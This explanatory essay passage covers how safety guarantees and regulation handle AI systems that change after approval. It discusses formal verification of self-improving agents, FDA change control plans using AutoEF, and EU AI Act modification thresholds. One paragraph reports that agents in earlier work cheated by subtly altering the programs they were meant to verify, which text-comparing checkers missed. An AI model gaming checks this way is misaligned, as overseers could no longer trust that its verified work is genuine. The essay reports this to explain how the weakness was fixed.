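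Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other attempt. Red is then worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green only 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red, although pressing green both times would pay more. An agent like this could gain by modifying itself to plan ahead. The first result for step-by-step agents excludes such cases by assuming that the agent has no coordination problems. Demski and colleagues themselves call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and they then try more limited ones.

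### Proofs around a neural network

All of these results concern programs or agents that someone has described exactly. Most of what a modern AI system can do comes from its weights, and proving anything useful about those is much harder.

Line 2 of the payment program enforces the limit by itself, so the firm can protect it and let the rest change. A neural network usually has no separate part like this. Each weight contributes to many behaviours, and a single training step can change nearly all the weights. Even a tiny edit can have a large effect, as GPT-6 Astra's did, so small changes aren't necessarily safe.

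The size of networks also makes proofs difficult. In one simple kind of network, each node either passes on its signal or outputs zero. With 300 nodes, there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools can rule out many combinations at once, but the largest models have far more than 300 nodes. Even with enough computing power, someone would have to state the property exactly. "At most £500" is easy to state, but nobody knows how to define "harmful advice" precisely enough for a proof.

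*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers a statistical guarantee, which requires the range of models an agent can reach to stay limited relative to its data. Another approach is to prove properties of the system around the network without proving anything about the network itself.

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies formal verification to agents that write and improve their own programs. A language model writes the agent's program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each call to a neural network has a contract, an exact condition that the output must meet. A wrapper around the network rejects outputs that break the contract, and if none passes, it returns a fallback that the verifier has already approved.

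For Clerk, the contract might allow only payments of up to £500 to accounts on file, with "ask a person" as the fallback. The guarantee doesn't depend on the weights, so it still holds if the system fine-tunes the network afterwards. But someone who downloaded the weights could run the network without the wrapper, so this kind of proof does little to limit the misuse of open-weight models.

Banerjee and colleagues report no contract violations on any of their tasks. In one test, which required adding notes to programs so that a verifier could prove them correct, their agent succeeded on 97.0% of the programs, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. In simulated airline customer service, an agent using an 8-billion-parameter model passed 52.6% of the tasks. It failed the rest without violating its contract, since an agent can satisfy a contract and still do its job badly.

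The guarantee also depends on the checkers that people supply. In earlier work on the task of adding notes, agents cheated by subtly changing the program they were supposed to verify, and checkers that compared the text missed it. Banerjee and colleagues use a checker that compares the programs' structure. A proof built on one of the older checkers would have been valid but would still have let the cheating through.

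Many updates, such as a note in Clerk's memory, are too loosely worded for a contract to cover. *DoppelVet* (2026) checks such updates empirically before an agent keeps them. It addresses cases where the agent's own verifier cannot distinguish two updates that have different effects on safety. Over ten generations of self-updating, it reduced the share of runs in which safety got worse at some point from 30.39% to 0.43%, and all runs had recovered by the end.

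That is a large improvement, but small risks add up over repeated updates, which doesn't happen in a proof by induction. If every ten updates had an independent 0.43% chance of making a system less safe, about 35% of systems would become less safe at least once in 1,000 updates.

Jiang considers it an open question whether a system can preserve a safety property through repeated self-modification when humans have no input into its goals, feedback, updates or actions. The agents that Banerjee and colleagues built don't settle the question, because people write the contracts.

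## Rules that cover changes after approval

Regulators can rarely demand proof covering every future version of a product, so they have to decide which changes need a new review. They can approve each new version, approve a range of changes in advance, or require developers to test a product before release for what it could later be modified to do.

In the United States, each version of a medical device normally needs approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told one manufacturer in a clearance letter that a company must notify it again before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The advantage is that the FDA sees evidence about the version patients will get.

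The drawback is that review delays updates. The FDA took 149 days to grant one request for AutoEF, a heart-imaging program. In that time, Cursor could have run more than 700 of the five-hour update cycles for its coding model, Composer. Even a ten-day review would hold up nearly 50 cycles. Delay can also harm patients if the update would have corrected errors.

### Approving a plan for changes

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without asking again, as long as it follows the plan's methods. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. It keeps the three parts that the FDA's 2024 edition explained in detail:

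- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance, and may say when the manufacturer will go back to an earlier version.
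- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The protocol must also specify what each new version is compared with. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of a hospital monitor wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The new version is allowed to detect fewer emergencies than the original device, as long as the difference stays within a fixed margin. Suppose the original detects 95% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. If the maker compared each update with the one before, five updates could lower detection to 85%. Comparing every update with the original keeps detection at 93% or above.

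### AutoEF's plan

AutoEF estimates the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. It uses neural networks to choose suitable ultrasound clips and calculate the estimate, and a clinician decides whether to accept the result. The FDA had already cleared the program when its developer, Caption Health, applied in September 2022 to add a plan for future changes.

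FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* lists four kinds of change that the plan allows. Caption Health may train the model on more data, add new ultrasound views of the heart, improve how the software runs the main algorithms, and make them faster. Before each release, it must test the whole program against expert measurements, using data it kept out of training. The plan also requires some new test data each time and limits how often the company may reuse a test set. Without such limits, Caption Health could keep adjusting the program until it did well on the same set of patients.

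One criterion requires the typical difference between AutoEF's estimates and the experts', calculated so that large errors count more, to be below 9.2 percentage points. In the original study of 186 patients, it was 7.21 points. An update could therefore make the typical error almost 28% larger and still meet this criterion. The FDA's summary gives only the key criteria, so the full plan may contain a stricter one, but the example shows why a fixed pass mark doesn't guarantee that an update is an improvement.

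Caption Health submitted no new performance tests with the plan, because the program hadn't changed. The FDA approved a method for making and testing future versions without seeing those versions' test results. This saves time, but it relies on the company to run the tests properly and hold back any version that fails. If a company departs from its plan, the FDA can seek a court order or have the devices seized.

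The FDA granted the request in February 2023. The order in Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) added this type of device to federal regulations in June 2026. Makers of similar programs can now use a less demanding route to approval, but they must meet the requirements in eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*. These include documenting planned changes, assessing their risks and giving users a version history. The version history matters because a doctor who doesn't know that a program has changed may misread its results.

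### Changes outside the plan

A version of AutoEF for children would fall outside the plan, because the FDA authorised the program only for adults. The FDA thinks it would usually be too hard to judge in advance whether a device would remain safe for a new purpose. Its invented examples show other limits:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming that the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin |
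| Skin-lesion software | Running it on new smartphones with suitable cameras | Using heat-sensing cameras, or giving the software directly to patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for a particular group of patients | Doing the same retraining but testing it against a different reference standard |

The ventilator example shows that the manufacturer has to follow the planned method as well as make the planned change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the current guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

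The hospital monitor is the most relevant example for general-purpose AI because the manufacturer retrained the model for one purpose and noticed that it had gained another ability. The new ability was useful, and the company wanted to advertise it. A company that ran only the tests in its protocol might miss a new ability, particularly one it had no commercial reason to look for.

A plan works best when a device has a narrow purpose, experts can measure its errors, and the manufacturer knows roughly how it wants to improve the device. AutoEF meets all three conditions, but a general-purpose model may meet none.

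### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess students. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and must do so again after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties for it.

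Under Article 43, a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

If schools use Abacus, the AI tutor, to assess what pupils have learned, it would probably be high-risk. Its provider could state in advance that Abacus will adjust the pace of lessons and the difficulty of questions for each pupil. If Abacus then starts giving away most of the answers, the provider can't easily claim to have planned that. But a provider that had written only "the system adapts to each pupil" might try, so how strict the exemption is depends on which descriptions assessors accept.

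There are no real cases to learn from yet, because the EU has delayed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

### A third of the original computing power

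General-purpose models have separate rules, and thousands of people fine-tune them. The EU therefore needs to decide when one of these people becomes a provider with legal duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the basic test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). Since this is hard to judge, the European Commission uses computing power as a rough guide. In European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifier becomes a provider if

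computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original model.

Suppose a company trained a model with 100 billion parameters using 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations. The threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A common estimate for ordinary training is 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the original training would have used about 17 trillion tokens, and a modifier would reach the threshold after training on about 5.6 trillion.

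Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attacks on filtered models, would take

6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁸ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

That is less than 1/18,000 of the threshold. For gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train, the threshold is roughly 700,000 GPU-hours on the same hardware. At $3 per GPU-hour, someone could spend $2 million retraining it without becoming a provider under this criterion.

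According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, modifiers who can't estimate how much computing power the original training took must use a substitute threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If a developer kept secret that its systemic-risk model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a modifier who couldn't estimate the figure would therefore face a threshold ten times lower than one who knew it.

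Most of those who become providers by modifying a model have duties that cover only the modification. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists these duties as documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy. But someone whose modification of a systemic-risk model crosses the threshold takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

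The computing power used for a modification is a poor guide to how much it changes what a model can do. Both the tool training that Davidson and colleagues studied and the attacks on unlearning that Che and colleagues ran had large effects with a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. A new harness may use no training compute.

Modifications can also add up. Suppose one start-up retrains a model using 20% of the original computing power and releases it, and a second start-up uses another 20% to retrain the new version. If each counts only its own work, neither reaches the one-third threshold, although together they have used 40%.

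The best defence of the criterion is that it determines who has to do the paperwork, and a low threshold would give thousands of small developers duties meant for large companies. A threshold based on computing power is also easier to check than one based on danger. These are good reasons not to treat everyone who fine-tunes a model as a provider. But removing a model's safeguards can take so little computing power that the person doing it is unlikely to come near the threshold, so regulators can't use it to find dangerous modifications. The underlying test of significant change would fit such a case better, though the Commission's FAQ gives only the compute figure for when a modifier becomes a provider.

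The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any further training by the provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider can't escape its duties by calling an update somebody else's product, but even a very large update doesn't automatically restart the process.

### Requiring tests that anticipate modification

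If most of those who modify a model have no duties, the original developer has to consider what they might do. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, and providers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

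Signatories promise to elicit a model's capabilities with methods at least as good as a realistic attacker's, and with tools and scaffolds like those its users will have. The methods may include fine-tuning. Evaluators should get enough time and computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with few safeguards. Signatories also agree to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

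The Code requires signatories to update a model's safety report if further training, new tools or more computing power per answer materially changes what the model can do. Signatories should normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

The leading American developers also have their own frameworks:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, says that tests should approximate what the attackers it has in mind could get from a model, including through custom training and scaffolds. A significant change in deployment, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model, can require a new assessment.
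- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, uses alert thresholds that are meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. Testers try to give the model the kind of scaffolding that people are likely to build around it.
- Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

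Anthropic didn't need a regulator's permission for that rewrite. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leaves much of the content to them. The rules therefore differ a good deal in legal force:

| Rule | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| US law on change control plans, and the special requirements for devices like AutoEF | Yes |
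| FDA guidance on how to write a plan | No, manufacturers may meet the legal requirements in another way |
| New EU assessment after a substantial modification | Yes, once the delayed duties begin |
| The Commission's one-third criterion | No, but it indicates how the Commission interprets the AI Act |
| EU duty to evaluate models with systemic risk | Yes |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | No, it is voluntary |
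| Company frameworks | Partly, where a law such as SB 53 requires companies to follow them |

Unlike the other approaches, testing for modification in advance doesn't depend on the modifier's cooperation. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it for crime won't submit a plan or ask for a new review. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss took such people into account. The weakness of testing in advance is that the developer has to leave a safety margin for modification methods that appear later.

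### Systems that learn from each customer

Continual learning fits badly with all of these rules. If a regulator had to approve every version of Abacus, it would have a new one to review for each pupil after every session. The compute criterion wouldn't cover these changes, because writing and reading notes doesn't train the model. It also wouldn't cover the misleading note and the new bank connection that changed Clerk, the invoice assistant.

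Tests that anticipate attackers don't fill the gap either, because they don't measure accidental drift. The Code's duty to update a safety report after a material change is more useful, but only if somebody notices the change. Because there are thousands of separate copies, the firm might not learn of a change until a parent reports it.

Approving a plan for changes in advance comes closest to a solution. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates and for versions that adapt to particular hospitals or patients. It suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what automatic updates can do. AutoEF isn't a test of this idea, since Caption Health freezes the model before each release and intends to use a single version throughout the United States.

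For Abacus, a regulator could approve how the tutor learns instead of each version it produces. The plan might let each copy of Abacus change its pace and examples, but require it to stop learning after eight sessions until the firm has tested it. The firm could support the plan with results from its 600 simulated pupils, much as Caption Health relied on a method for testing versions that didn't exist yet. The firm would also have to say how it will respond when a real pupil's copy changes in a way that no simulated pupil's copy did.
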